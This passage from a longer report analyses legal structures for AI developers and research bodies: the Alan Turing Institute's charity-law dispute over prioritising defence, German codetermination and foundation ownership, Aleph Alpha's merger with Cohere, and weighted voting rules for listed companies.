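BigScience avoided dependence on a few donors, but left nobody in charge of its model, BLOOM, after the workshop ended. BLOOM's licence forbids certain harmful uses and names the participants in BigScience as the licensor. If a company broke those terms, more than 1,000 people in dozens of countries would have to work out who could sue. Someone harmed by the model would have to work out whom to sue, and would probably pursue Hugging Face or another participant with money.

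OpenEuroLLM's contracts solve part of this problem, because each partner is a legal entity that can own and license what it builds. The partners still have to agree on who will maintain a jointly built model and answer complaints about it after the grant ends.

### Ten researchers and €5 million of computing

Suppose a cloud company has promised €5 million in computing to ten researchers, most of them in Germany, who want to release the weights of the models they train. At €2.50 per chip-hour, the gift covers two million chip-hours, enough to run 1,000 chips for about 83 days. It doesn't cover salaries, so the group also needs a legal form that can accept grants and employ people.

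Researchers could start work without registering an organisation, as BigScience did. But someone has to sign the contract for computing, and under German law a person who signs for an unregistered association is personally liable on the contract. The EU's AI Act also requires whoever provides a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, even if the weights are free.

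A French endowment fund would suit a single large donor better than a group that hopes for state grants. A Belgian international association makes sense for institutions from several countries, but it requires a royal decree, and ten people who want to start training soon gain little from waiting for one. A Dutch foundation is quick to create and would protect the purpose well, but the researchers would have to trust whoever sat on its board.

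That leaves the two German forms. A charitable limited company needs €25,000 in capital and suits a group that wants a university or a donor foundation as its owner. The registered association needs seven founding members and no capital. It is the better choice here because it gives each of the ten an equal vote and lets researchers join or leave without transferring shares.

The association's articles should go beyond promoting research, since that purpose would allow the group to keep its weights secret. They could include a rule such as:

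> The association publishes the weights of each model within six months of completing its training, unless an independent tester finds that publication would seriously endanger the public.

The exception matters because nobody can recall weights once others have downloaded them. The articles should also require every member's consent to change this rule. Otherwise, a court might treat the rule as a detail of how the association works rather than as part of its purpose, and eight of the ten members could then delete it. However, requiring unanimity would let a single member block even a sensible correction.

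The cloud company should commit to the full €5 million before training starts, because otherwise it could threaten to withdraw halfway through. It can have a seat on an advisory council, but the association would lose its research exception if the company had both control of the board and early access to the models. If some of the ten later want to sell a product, the association can own shares in their company. The members who are staying should negotiate that stake before the others leave.

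## Running an AI charity that depends on government money: the Alan Turing Institute

The ten researchers could ask their cloud company to commit its whole gift before training starts. A charity that depends on government grants has less control over its main funder, because a new minister may want different research. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, faced this problem in July 2025, when the technology secretary told it to concentrate on defence. Under English charity law, the Institute's trustees decide whether to do so, whoever funds the research.

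### Six members and one main funder

The Alan Turing Institute is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee. Its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) quotes the charity's object from the articles of association as "the furtherance of education for the public benefit". The education must concern the data sciences, and the articles list research, public outreach and knowledge sharing as the main ways to provide it. The object mentions neither defence nor AI safety.

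The institute's six members are the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford and Warwick, University College London, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). EPSRC is also the main funder and is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes much of the government's research money.

Membership gives EPSRC little control. Each founding member can propose candidates for one seat on the board, but the board makes the appointment. The board must have at least as many independent trustees as members' nominees, and the chair, who is independent, has a casting vote. If each member has one vote, any two of the six can block a change to the Institute's object, because the other four would not have the 75% of votes required. The change would also need the Charity Commission's consent under section 198 of the Charities Act 2011.

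EPSRC's power over the Institute comes mainly from its funding. In the year to March 2025, the Institute received £37.1 million of its £49 million income (76%) from government grants and contracts, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*. The share was 59% four years earlier. The Institute had £11.1 million in free reserves, enough to replace EPSRC's core grant for about seven months.

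### What the law asks of trustees

The trustees are also the company's directors. Section 172(2) of the Companies Act requires them to pursue the charity's purpose instead of the members' benefit, so they do not have to please EPSRC just because it is a member. They must further that purpose for the public benefit, manage the charity's money prudently and answer to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. *The essential trustee*, the Commission's main guidance for trustees, uses "must" for legal duties and "should" for good practice. It also notes that the law generally protects trustees who act honestly and reasonably.

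Trustees must also decide independently of the state. Roberts's *Enshrining the independence principle* points out that no statute sets out this rule, so it rests on case law and the regulator's reading of it. The Charity Commission's *The Independence of Charities from the State* accepts that a government can set up a charity, fund it and give it a public function. But the charity must exist to pursue its own purpose, and trustees cannot accept money on terms that require them to pursue the funder's objectives or obey its decisions as it makes them.

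Trustees can accept detailed conditions if these match how they want to pursue the charity's purpose. They could accept a five-year grant for research on protecting power grids, for example, because they would know at the outset what they were agreeing to. They could not accept a grant for whatever projects a ministry selects each spring, because the ministry would keep making decisions that belong to the trustees.

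Scottish law is more explicit about ministerial control. *What to watch out for*, guidance from the Scottish charity regulator (OSCR), describes how the regulator removed Scottish Natural Heritage, a conservation body, from the register in April 2007 because the Act of Parliament that created it let ministers give it directions, even though its purposes were charitable. Britain's technology secretary has no comparable legal power over the Institute.

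### From the £100 million grant to the minister's letter

EPSRC had shaped the Institute well before the minister wrote. According to a review published by EPSRC (2024), an expert panel recommended five more years of funding with conditions, most importantly a change in governance. The Institute amended its articles in February 2024. Until then its members had appointed their own trustees, so the funder's pressure made the board more independent of the members, including EPSRC.

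In May 2024 EPSRC awarded the Institute £100 million over five years. The grant began at £18 million for 2024-25 and rises by £1 million a year to £22 million in 2028-29.

The Institute then narrowed its work, reviewing more than 100 research projects and closing, spinning out or completing 78 of them. It reports these decisions in its account of the year to March 2025 and says they followed a strategy that the board had set in line with EPSRC's conditions. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute fellowship programme boosted by $1m from Meta* attributes the decisions to the minister's letter, but he wrote it more than three months after that year ended, so the government's influence on the closures came through EPSRC instead.

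Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the Institute's chair, Doug Gurr, in July 2025. He told the Institute to "reform itself further to prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities", according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025). Sovereign capabilities are technologies that a country controls itself. Kyle also wanted the Institute to depend less on government funding from 2026-27. The two demands are in tension because the main customers for defence research are government departments and agencies.

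The Institute welcomed the letter and promised to step up its defence work. It had already told about 50 of its 400-plus employees that they might lose their jobs.

### The complaint and the resignation

In August 2025 the Guardian reported that staff had complained to the Charity Commission, raising eight concerns about the Institute's governance and culture. They accused the board of failing to provide strategic direction and accountability, and feared that the Institute would collapse if the government withdrew its funding. The BBC reported allegations that leaders had misused public funds and overseen a toxic culture.

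Gurr, who has since left his post as chair, denied the allegations and told the BBC that an independent investigation had found no substance in them. The Institute had also said that an independent investigation into an earlier complaint, made to UKRI, found no concerns. UKRI had passed that complaint to the Institute's own whistleblowing team because the Institute is an independent legal entity. An investigation arranged by the charity under investigation carries less weight than one by its regulator.

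The chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned on 27 August 2025 and stayed to work her notice. She said the reorganisation was nearly complete and the Institute needed new leadership for its next phase. Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reports that the Charity Commission had opened a compliance case by 5 September.

### How far the regulator went

In a compliance case, the Charity Commission questions trustees and examines documents without opening a statutory inquiry. If it finds weaknesses, it can give the trustees formal advice on how to meet their duties. The advice is not binding, but ignoring it makes tougher action more likely.

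An official warning under section 75A of the Charities Act 2011 is a more serious step. The Commission can issue one when it considers there has been a breach of duty or other misconduct or mismanagement. It can publish the warning, which may frighten donors, and can treat a failure to correct the breach as further misconduct or mismanagement.

The Commission has its strongest powers once it opens a statutory inquiry under section 46. It can then compel people to give evidence, suspend trustees, freeze the charity's money or appoint an interim manager. In serious cases it can remove trustees. It does not have to try advice or a warning first.

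In March 2026 the Charity Commission closed its case on the Institute, giving the trustees formal advice and opening no inquiry. This suggests the Commission saw problems it trusted the board to fix. The outcome does not settle whether the turn towards defence is lawful, which only a court or tribunal could do. Outsiders may also learn little from such a case, because the Commission publishes concluding statements on compliance cases only in exceptional circumstances and withdraws them after two years, according to its *Case concluding statements*.

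The Attorney General can also sue to protect a charity's purpose. So can a person with a sufficient interest in the charity, if the Commission or the High Court gives permission. A researcher who merely regrets the end of a project would struggle to show such an interest.

### Two reviews and a new chief executive

Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'* reports that UKRI published its own review over the Easter weekend of 2026. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* praises the Institute's science but finds its strategic alignment and value for money unsatisfactory. The review panel wanted a single mission "with national resilience, security and defence at its core". It also called for outside scientific advice, a framework for measuring value for money, and key stakeholders on the board. UKRI asked for a plan by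 September 2026, to be examined by an independent assessor.

A defence expert could be a useful trustee, but the recommendation about the board needs care. The Charity Commission states that trustees are not delegates of whoever appoints them, and that a funder cannot properly demand a seat to protect its own interest. A trustee from a ministry would have to put the Institute's purpose first and leave the room when the board discussed money from that ministry.

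In October 2026, the new chief executive, George Williamson, argued that Britain should not rely on foreign AI that somebody else could switch off (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). He counts climate problems as part of national security and still wants the Institute to work on weather forecasting and agriculture, according to UA.News' *ATI head Williamson urges Britain to develop its own AI*.

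A midterm review reported on 30 November 2026 found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). The finding is good news for the grant, but it is little help in judging the trustees' independence, because a charity could give its funder excellent value while letting the funder make all its decisions.

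### Can trustees turn to defence because the funder asks?

The case for the trustees starts with the Institute's charitable object, which is wide enough to cover much defence research. Software that detects attacks on a water company's control systems, for instance, is a data science subject, and publishing research on it educates people. The Institute was also doing defence work long before Kyle wrote. Trustees can agree with a minister without taking orders from him, and events gave these trustees their own reasons to agree. For example, UA.News reports that the US government temporarily blocked the release of Anthropic's latest models outside the United States in June 2026.

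The Institute also has to stay solvent, and in 2024-25 it spent £9.2 million more than it received. Without the core grant it would soon have to dismiss researchers in health and climate as well as defence. Trustees who let that happen on principle might fail in their duty to look after the charity's resources. They can properly accept some unwanted conditions if the alternative is closing the Institute.

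However, the minister's letter reads as an instruction, and the Institute said publicly that it was responding to the government's call. If the trustees changed direction because he told them to, they acted for the government and not for the charity, even if every new project fits the charity's object. The need to stay solvent can justify accepting a restrictive grant, but not handing over decisions that the law reserves for trustees, because any funder could then buy control of a charity by making itself indispensable.

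Secrecy is a separate difficulty. In *McGovern v Attorney-General* (1982), the High Court held that research is charitable only if, among other things, those behind it intend to share the resulting knowledge. Classified work for an intelligence agency may never reach the public. The Institute runs its defence and security programme through a trading subsidiary, Turing Innovations Limited, which earned £14.4 million in 2024-25 and passed the previous year's profit to the charity. A subsidiary can do work that is not charitable, but if secret contracts became most of the whole group's work, the trustees would struggle to explain how they were still furthering education.

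On balance, trustees can lawfully move a charity with this object towards defence, provided that they choose to do so for the charity's sake and much of the research remains publishable. The published record shows that the Institute's board oversaw a new strategy, but not how it weighed Kyle's demand. Because the same decision could be lawful or unlawful depending on the trustees' reasons, the board's minutes would be the best evidence of whether it acted lawfully.

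The Institute's broad object also leaves other research unprotected. In 2019 DeepMind and the Aphorism Foundation each gave the Institute £1 million to support its work on safe and ethical AI, and £637,000 of the total remained in March 2025. The accounts class both gifts as unrestricted, so it is mainly the trustees' own designation that reserves the remaining money for that work. A donor who wants a firmer commitment can make a restricted gift, which trustees must spend on the stated purpose.

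### What the board should minute

The Charity Commission describes how an independent charity would negotiate with a government. A board facing a demand like Kyle's could turn that description into the following record:

1. Attach the demand, and note whether it is a condition of an existing grant, a condition of a future one or only a minister's wish. A letter cannot by itself rewrite a grant agreement that runs to 2029.
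2. Set the proposed work against the object, project by project, and say which results the charity will be able to publish.
3. List conflicts of interest and who left the room. At the Institute these go beyond the funder. Its five member universities charged it £3.8 million for staff time and other costs in 2024-25, so their nominees may care which projects survive. Any adviser or observer from the funder should leave too.
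4. Record the charity's own legal and financial advice. Advice from the funder's lawyers doesn't count.
5. Cost the alternatives, including refusal. The minutes should show how many months the reserves would last, which jobs would go and which other funders the charity approached.
6. State what the trustees asked the funder to change, and what it conceded. They should keep the right to select projects, publish results, hire staff and raise money elsewhere.
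7. Give the reasons for the decision in terms of the charity's purpose, record any dissent and set a date for reviewing it.

If the trustees are still unsure, they can ask the Commission for advice under section 110 of the Charities Act. Trustees who follow that advice are generally safe from a later claim that they breached their duties, as long as they gave the Commission all the relevant facts.

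A minute that reads "The minister has asked us to prioritise defence, and the trustees agreed" would be damaging evidence in an inquiry. A better one might read:

> The trustees considered whether to refuse the request, accept it in part or accept it in full. They will expand research on protecting power and water networks, because it advances public understanding of data science and the charity can publish most of the results. They will not let the department select projects. Two trustees voted against the decision because they expect health research to suffer.

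## Giving employees or a foundation a say: German law

Employees of large German companies elect some of the board. This is a form of codetermination, the legal right of employees to fill board seats or approve certain management decisions. By contrast, when employees of the Alan Turing Institute lost confidence in its board, they had to complain to a regulator. Several of Germany's biggest companies have a foundation or trust as their controlling owner, so an outside buyer cannot take control simply by offering more money. An AI developer worried about its investors could use either arrangement, although employees and foundations have interests of their own.

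### Whose orders a manager takes

Under section 76 of the German Stock Corporation Act, the management board of a stock corporation (*Aktiengesellschaft*, or AG) runs the business on its own responsibility. Shareholders normally cannot order it to release a model, even if they all agree. The supervisory board appoints the managers for up to five years and can dismiss them early only for good cause, such as a gross breach of duty or a shareholders' vote of no confidence. A parent company can, however, give the managers binding instructions if it has a domination agreement with the AG.

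The supervisory board cannot run the business, but it can veto certain transactions. The articles or the board itself must list the types of transaction that need its consent, and an AI developer could put the release of any highly capable model on that list. If the board refuses consent, the managers can ask the shareholders to overrule it, which takes 75% of the votes cast.

Managers of a limited company (*Gesellschaft mit beschränkter Haftung*, or GmbH) have much less independence. They must follow the shareholders' lawful instructions, and the shareholders can remove them at any time unless the articles require good cause. Most German start-ups choose this form, partly because it is cheaper and investors like the control. If a cautious founder runs a GmbH but owns only a minority of it, the other shareholders could together order the founder to launch a model and dismiss them for refusing.

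### Counting seats and votes

Once a company has more than 500 employees, they elect one third of its supervisory board. A GmbH of that size must create a supervisory board if it has none, but its shareholders still appoint the managers. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, the Codetermination Act of 1976 gives employees half the seats, and the supervisory board appoints the managers even in a GmbH.

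A company with between 2,001 and 10,000 employees has at least 12 board members. On a board of 12, the shareholders choose six, and the other six are four members of staff, one of them a senior executive, and two trade union representatives. If no candidate for chair wins the votes of two thirds of the board, the shareholders' six members choose the chair. If a vote is tied and the repeat vote is also tied, the chair gets a second vote.

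Suppose Larkfield were a German stock corporation with 3,000 employees, and its supervisory board had to approve each major release.

| How the board votes on a release | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' six in favour, employees' six against | 6 | 6 | Tie, so the board votes again |
| The same split, with the chair now voting twice | 7 | 6 | Approved |
| The senior executive joins the shareholders' six | 7 | 5 | Approved |
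| One of the shareholders' six abstains | 5 | 6 | Refused |

The employees cannot block a release alone, but they can if one of the shareholders' members joins them. A stock corporation's articles may let the holder of particular shares appoint up to a third of the shareholders' members, so a founder could arrange for a guardian foundation with a single share to name two of Larkfield's six. If both sided with the employees, the board would reject the release by eight votes to four. Shareholders with 75% of the votes could still overrule the board if the managers asked them to, but they would have to do so openly.

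Choosing managers takes longer. A candidate first needs eight of the 12 votes. If nobody gets them, a mediation committee has a month to make a proposal, and seven votes are then enough. The chair gets a second vote only if that round also fails. The shareholders' side can therefore install its own chief executive over the employees' objections, but only after some weeks of public argument.

### The works council and AI in the office

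Employees in workplaces with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, which is separate from the supervisory board. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. Since a reform in 2021, the employer must also tell the council about plans to use AI in working procedures, and cannot dispute the need for an outside expert when the council has to assess an AI system. The two sides still have to agree on who the expert is and what the work will cost.

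The Hamburg labour court identified a limit to these rights in January 2024. A manufacturer had allowed its staff to use ChatGPT in a web browser through their private accounts and had issued guidelines for doing so. The group's works council asked for an urgent order to stop this. The court refused because the employer could not see what employees typed into their accounts and so could not monitor them. It also held that the guidelines concerned how people did their work, which an employer may decide alone. The result would probably have been different if staff had used company accounts with usage logs.

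A works council's rights cover AI that an employer uses on or with its own staff. At an AI developer, the council could negotiate over software that scores the company's engineers, but it has no say over a similar product that the company sells to a police force. It is useful to a safety mission mainly because its members are organised employees who have legal protection against dismissal and hear about the company's plans early.

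### How technology companies stay outside

Most AI start-ups are too small for board-level codetermination, and they may remain exempt even as they grow. Under the one-third rule, a parent company counts a subsidiary's employees only if it has a domination agreement with the subsidiary or has formally integrated it. Without either, a group with 50 people in its holding company and 450 in each of two subsidiaries can employ 950 people in Germany without having to give them any board seats. The 1976 Act is stricter, because all of the group's German employees count towards the controlling company's 2,000-employee threshold.

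German courts generally don't count employees abroad toward the size thresholds, so an AI developer with 400 people in Berlin and 2,000 in London and San Francisco is below the first threshold. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law permits a related German rule, under which only employees in Germany can vote for a company's supervisory board. A shareholder had challenged the rule at the travel group TUI, which had about 10,000 employees in Germany and 40,000 elsewhere in the EU.

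Becoming a European company, or SE (*Societas Europaea*), a type of stock corporation under EU law, is a more durable way to avoid employee board seats. Before registering an SE, management normally negotiates with employees' representatives over board seats. If they reach no agreement, fallback rules broadly preserve whatever rights the employees already had. A company that converts with 450 employees and no employee directors can therefore grow to 5,000 employees without having to add any employee directors. Major structural changes can reopen the negotiations, but ordinary hiring usually does not. In 2024 the EU Court of Justice also held that an SE formed without employees did not have to start negotiations after acquiring subsidiaries that had employees.

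The software group SAP was already large when it became an SE in 2014, so its employees had codetermination rights to preserve. Its agreement gave employees half the board seats but allowed SAP to shrink the board to 12 members, in which case the unions would have lost the separate ballot for their own candidates. The unions IG Metall and ver.di sued. The EU court ruled in October 2022 that a company converting into an SE must keep such a ballot where national law had guaranteed one, and must open it to unions representing its employees in other countries. The ruling protects employees who already have codetermination, so it doesn't help those at a start-up that converts early.

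The German AI developer Aleph Alpha is too small for the one-third rule to apply. It employs about 200 people at four German sites, according to AWP's *Aleph Alpha*, which is fewer than half the number that would trigger the rule. The German parliament's lobbying register listed it as a GmbH as of 31 July (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). Black Forest Labs, the Freiburg maker of the FLUX image models, had about 50 employees at the end of 2025. Its parent is an American corporation, and the German statutes would not apply to that parent however large the Freiburg office became.

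DeepL, the translation company in Cologne, reported more than 1,000 employees in 2025, some of them abroad. If more than 500 worked in Germany, an ordinary German company of that size would have to give employees a third of the seats on its supervisory board. But DeepL is an SE (a European company), so its employees' rights depend on the arrangement it made when it became one, not on its current size.

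### "EU Inc."

The European Commission proposed another EU-wide company form, "EU Inc.", in March 2026. Founders could register a company online within 48 hours and follow largely the same company rules throughout the EU. No one can use the form until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

Trade unions, including the European Trade Union Confederation, object that founders could register in a country without employee directors and then hire most of their staff in Germany. The Commission answers that national employment law would continue to apply. This is a good answer for works councils, whose rights depend on where people work, but a much weaker one for board seats, which depend on the company's legal form and where it is registered. The practical loss might still be modest for AI start-ups, since converting to an SE early already has much the same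 effect.

### What employee directors change

Companies with employee directors differ from others in size and age, so comparing them directly reveals little about the directors' effect. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, avoided this problem by studying a legal reform. Until August 1994, even small German stock corporations had to give employees a third of the board seats. The reform abolished this requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but most older ones still had to comply. The researchers compared corporations founded shortly before the change with those founded shortly after, and used limited companies, which the reform did not affect, to check for other differences between the years.

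"Labor in the Boardroom" found that giving employees a third of board seats had no effect on wages, the gap between high and low earners, or labour's share of income. Companies that kept employee directors held more fixed assets, around 40% more on some estimates, although the margins of error were wide. Investors had long feared that employee directors would push up pay and so discourage investment. Employees with a third of the seats can be outvoted, so the results may not carry over to boards where they have half.

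The evidence on those boards is less clear. Gorton and Schmid (2004), in *Capital, Labor, and the Firm*, found that companies with equal representation traded at a 31% discount to companies where employees had one third. The many other differences between companies above and below the 2,000-employee threshold make this comparison less reliable. Kim, Maug and Schneider (2018), in *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism*, found that when an industry ran into trouble, companies with equal representation protected skilled employees, but not unskilled ones, against layoffs. The skilled employees earned about 3.3% less in return.

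### Would they defend safety or jobs?

None of these researchers studied safety, but their results suggest that employee directors pay attention to keeping jobs, particularly those of the skilled staff who make up most of an AI laboratory. That would sometimes help protect safety work. When Larkfield's directors cut the safety team from thirty people to two, employee directors would have had a reason to fight the cut to save jobs, whatever they thought about catastrophic risk.

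A delayed release is harder, because the revenue pays their colleagues' salaries, and at a start-up many of those colleagues also own shares or options. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back and the board resigned. Many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale, though they may also have thought the board was wrong. In 2018, by contrast, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on analysing drone footage for the US military, and Google let the contract lapse. Employees can care a great deal about a mission but may interpret it differently from its founder.

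Employee members of the supervisory board have the same duties as the shareholders' members, to the company as a whole, so the law does not make them responsible for protecting the mission. They must also keep the company's secrets, and a member who leaked alarming test results to a newspaper would risk dismissal and a claim for damages. But any single member can require the managers to report to the board on the company's affairs, which could include a model's test results.

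Employee representatives on a supervisory board have to know what to ask for. They held half the seats on Volkswagen's board throughout the years when it sold cars with software that cheated emissions tests. A developer that wants its employees to protect safety would do better to require that the board see the full test results before it votes on a release, and to support a candidate from the safety team in the board elections.

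### Votes in one place, profits in another

A foundation can hold a company for decades without needing to sell. Germany's best-known examples work in different ways.

The Carl Zeiss Foundation, which the physicist Ernst Abbe set up in 1889, owns the optics company Carl Zeiss AG and the glassmaker Schott AG. It is a foundation in the strict legal sense, without members. It holds the votes and the right to the dividends, and its articles forbid it to sell its shares in either company. Carl Zeiss AG can still sell shares in its subsidiaries, and has listed its medical technology business.

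Bosch separates capital from votes. The charitable Robert Bosch Stiftung holds about 94% of the capital, which entitles it to about that share of any dividends, but it has no votes. About 93% of the votes belong to Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, a trust partnership with almost no capital. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, goes further. A charitable company, the Dieter Schwarz Stiftung, has 99.9% of the capital without votes, and a trust partnership has the other 0.1% with all the votes. The arrangement also helps the charities keep their tax status, which running a business could endanger. Although "Stiftung" means "foundation", both charities are limited companies, so the state authorities that supervise foundations do not oversee them.

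An AI developer could copy this by giving investors shares with a right to profits but few or no votes, and giving the votes to a trust with a safety mission. A hostile bidder could then buy every investor's shares and still not control the company. But the mission would depend on the people in the trust, who answer to no outside shareholder and may choose their own successors. These people can come from a small circle. Gerd Chrzanowski, who runs the Schwarz Group, was also a partner in the Bosch trust until 31 March 2026. Bosch announced that he left because the two groups' businesses increasingly overlapped.

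Control by a foundation or trust does not give employees seats on the board either. Lidl's main company is a limited partnership with a foundation as its general partner, and the 1976 Act does not cover that combination. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark changed their managers less often and survived longer than others. That stability is an advantage for a mission that needs decades, but a long-term owner can also persist with the wrong goal.

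### Who owns Aleph Alpha

Bosch and Schwarz both invested in Aleph Alpha at the end of 2023, but their ownership structures did not make them equally committed to it. In January 2026 Schwarz Group (2026) announced that it would buy the shares held by Bosch's venture capital arm and called itself a "long-term, reliable anchor investor". According to Esslinger Zeitung's *Bosch steigt bei Aleph Alpha aus*, Bosch explained that Aleph Alpha had moved towards government, retail and finance, sectors that mattered little to Bosch's own business.

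The founder, Jonas Andrulis, was still the largest shareholder at that point, with 28%. Schwarz held just under 14% and Bosch about 6%, according to the press reports collected in heise online's *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha*, so the purchase would take Schwarz to about a fifth. Both investors reportedly also had vetoes over certain decisions. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, treated even this minority stake as a possible source of power. Its *Laufende Fusionskontrollverfahren* (2026) describes a Schwarz company acquiring "competitively significant influence" over Aleph Alpha, and records the application of 16 February but not the outcome. Every GmbH must file a list of shareholders with the commercial register, and Aleph Alpha's would show whether the shares have been transferred.

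Andrulis founded Aleph Alpha in 2019 to make Europe independent in AI. If his votes matched his shares, his 28% was enough to block a change to the articles, which takes 75% of the votes cast in a GmbH. But it did not keep him in charge. He stepped down as chief executive in October 2025, and one of his two successors, Reto Spörri, was a former Schwarz manager. The company's finances weakened his position further. In 2025 it lost €34.1 million on revenue of €41.5 million, and its bank balance fell from €92.8 million to €67.8 million (Aleph Alpha's *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*).

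Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their combination on 24 April 2026 and signed a binding agreement on 16 September (Cohere and Aleph Alpha, *Cohere und Aleph Alpha unterzeichnen Vereinbarung*, 2026). The combined company will keep Cohere's name, have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and employ more than 1,000 people. Marchandon, in *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*, reported that the deal still needed regulatory approval. In late November the German press was still describing an agreed merger, with no announcement that it had closed. Aleph Alpha's existing shareholders should therefore be treated as its owners until a closing is announced.

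Cohere is in effect taking over Aleph Alpha, although the companies call the deal a merger. Cohere's shareholders will get about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%, according to a Handelsblatt report cited in CNA's *Canada's AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe*. On those figures, Andrulis's stake falls from 28% to 2.8%, and he loses any power to block a change to the articles. Schwarz's stake falls from a fifth to about 2%.

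Schwarz is also putting €500 million into Cohere. It is leading a funding round that aims to raise up to C$7 billion at a valuation of about C$35.7 billion (€23.9 billion), according to *Cohere*, an article in the German magazine digital-magazin. If the whole €500 million bought ordinary shares at that price, it would add about 2% to Schwarz's stake, bringing it to roughly 4%. The companies have not published the investment terms, which may include special rights. Schwarz's cloud service, STACKIT, will also supply computing capacity to the combined company, which could give Schwarz more influence than 4% of the votes would.

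The German state is seeking a different kind of influence by paying one euro for a stake in Cohere that carries extensive special rights. The digital ministry confirmed the plan to dpa-AFX on 26 November, according to *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere*. In return, Cohere promises to strengthen Germany's competitiveness in AI and to secure jobs, research and investment there. The ministry is considering a larger stake, which a confidential €4 billion item in the 2027 budget might fund, according to *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere*, which draws on reporting by Der Spiegel.

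The one-euro stake resembles the guardian's share that could have protected Larkfield's mission, but its purpose is digital sovereignty rather than safety. Cohere could abandon its safety testing without breaking any of the promises the ministry has described. How strongly those promises bind Cohere depends on whether they are in its articles or only in a contract, and on what the state can do if Cohere moves the research to Toronto anyway.

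Employees in Germany will gain little power over the combined company. Its parent, Cohere, is Canadian, and Canadian law gives employees no right to board seats. If Aleph Alpha remains a GmbH, its managers will take instructions from Cohere. If its German workforce grew beyond 500, the employees could elect a third of that subsidiary's supervisory board, but Cohere would still appoint the managers and, as the only shareholder, could override the board's refusal to consent.

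## Keeping control after a listing: weighted voting in Hong Kong, Singapore and London

The merger with Cohere would shrink Jonas Andrulis's stake in a single step. Many founders of AI developers lose control more gradually, because their companies sell new shares to pay for computing power and each new share normally carries a vote. Weighted voting rights slow this loss by letting the founder keep a class of shares with more votes each, often ten, while the public buys ordinary shares with one. A private company can go further. DeepSeek reportedly gave its commercial investors no votes, according to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026). Stock exchanges limit how listed companies can weight votes.

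A founder with most of the votes can choose most of the directors, refuse a takeover and ignore shareholders who want a model released sooner. That helps a safety mission as long as the founder believes in it. If Larkfield's founder decides in five years that outside testing is a waste of money, the founder can use the same votes to protect that decision.

### How a small stake becomes a majority

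Suppose a founder owns a fraction x of a company's shares and each of those shares carries k votes, while everyone else's shares carry one. The founder then has kx votes for every 1 − x votes held by others, so the founder's share of all the votes is:

kx / (kx + 1 − x)

A shareholder with 20% of the shares at ten votes each holds 2 / (2 + 0.8), or 71.4%, of the votes if all other shares carry one vote each. To hold a fraction t of the votes, a shareholder with k votes per share needs t / (t + k(1 − t)) of the shares.

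| Votes per founder share | Stake that gives half the votes | Stake that gives three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 23.1% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 13.0% |

A founder needs more than half the votes to pass an ordinary resolution, and three quarters to change a British company's articles. The extra votes attached to weighted shares normally count towards changing the articles in London, but not in Hong Kong or Singapore.

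### The three rulebooks

Hong Kong and Singapore began allowing companies with weighted voting to list on their main markets in 2018. Hong Kong's rules are in chapter 8A of its listing rules, *Weighted Voting Rights*, published by HKEX, the company that runs the exchange. In July 2026 the exchange loosened the limits on company size, votes per share and the founder's stake (HKEX, *Listing Framework Competitiveness Review*, 2026). London's current rules date from July 2024.

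| | Hong Kong | Singapore | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may hold the shares | Directors at the time of listing, directly or through their own vehicles | Named individuals or groups, with a director responsible for each group | Directors, employees and existing shareholders, including institutions that invested before the listing |
| Most votes per share | 10, or 20 if the company is worth at least HK$40 billion | 10 | No limit |
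| Holders' minimum stake at listing | 10% together, or 5% if worth at least HK$4 billion | None | None |
| Minimum company size | HK$20 billion, or HK$6 billion with yearly revenue of HK$600 million | Nothing beyond the ordinary listing tests | £30 million, as for other companies |
| Always one vote a share | Changes to the articles or to class rights, independent directors, auditors, voluntary winding up | The same, plus reverse takeovers and delisting | No such list, though only the listed shares count in some votes, such as one to delist |
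| When the extra votes lapse | The holder dies, leaves the board, becomes unfit to be a director or transfers the shares | The holder transfers the shares or the responsible director leaves or dies, unless other shareholders agree otherwise | On most transfers, and after ten years for institutions |

London's rules used to be much stricter. From December 2021 its premium segment, the tier with the highest standards, allowed weighted voting only for directors, with at most 20 votes per share and for no more than five years. Directors could use the extra votes to prevent their own removal, but on other matters only after someone had taken control of the company, so the shares worked mainly as a defence against takeovers. Founders who wanted stronger voting rights had to list in the less prestigious standard segment, as the founders of Deliveroo and Wise did. The 2024 rules merged the two segments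 and removed the cap on votes, the restrictions on their use and, for individuals, the time limit.

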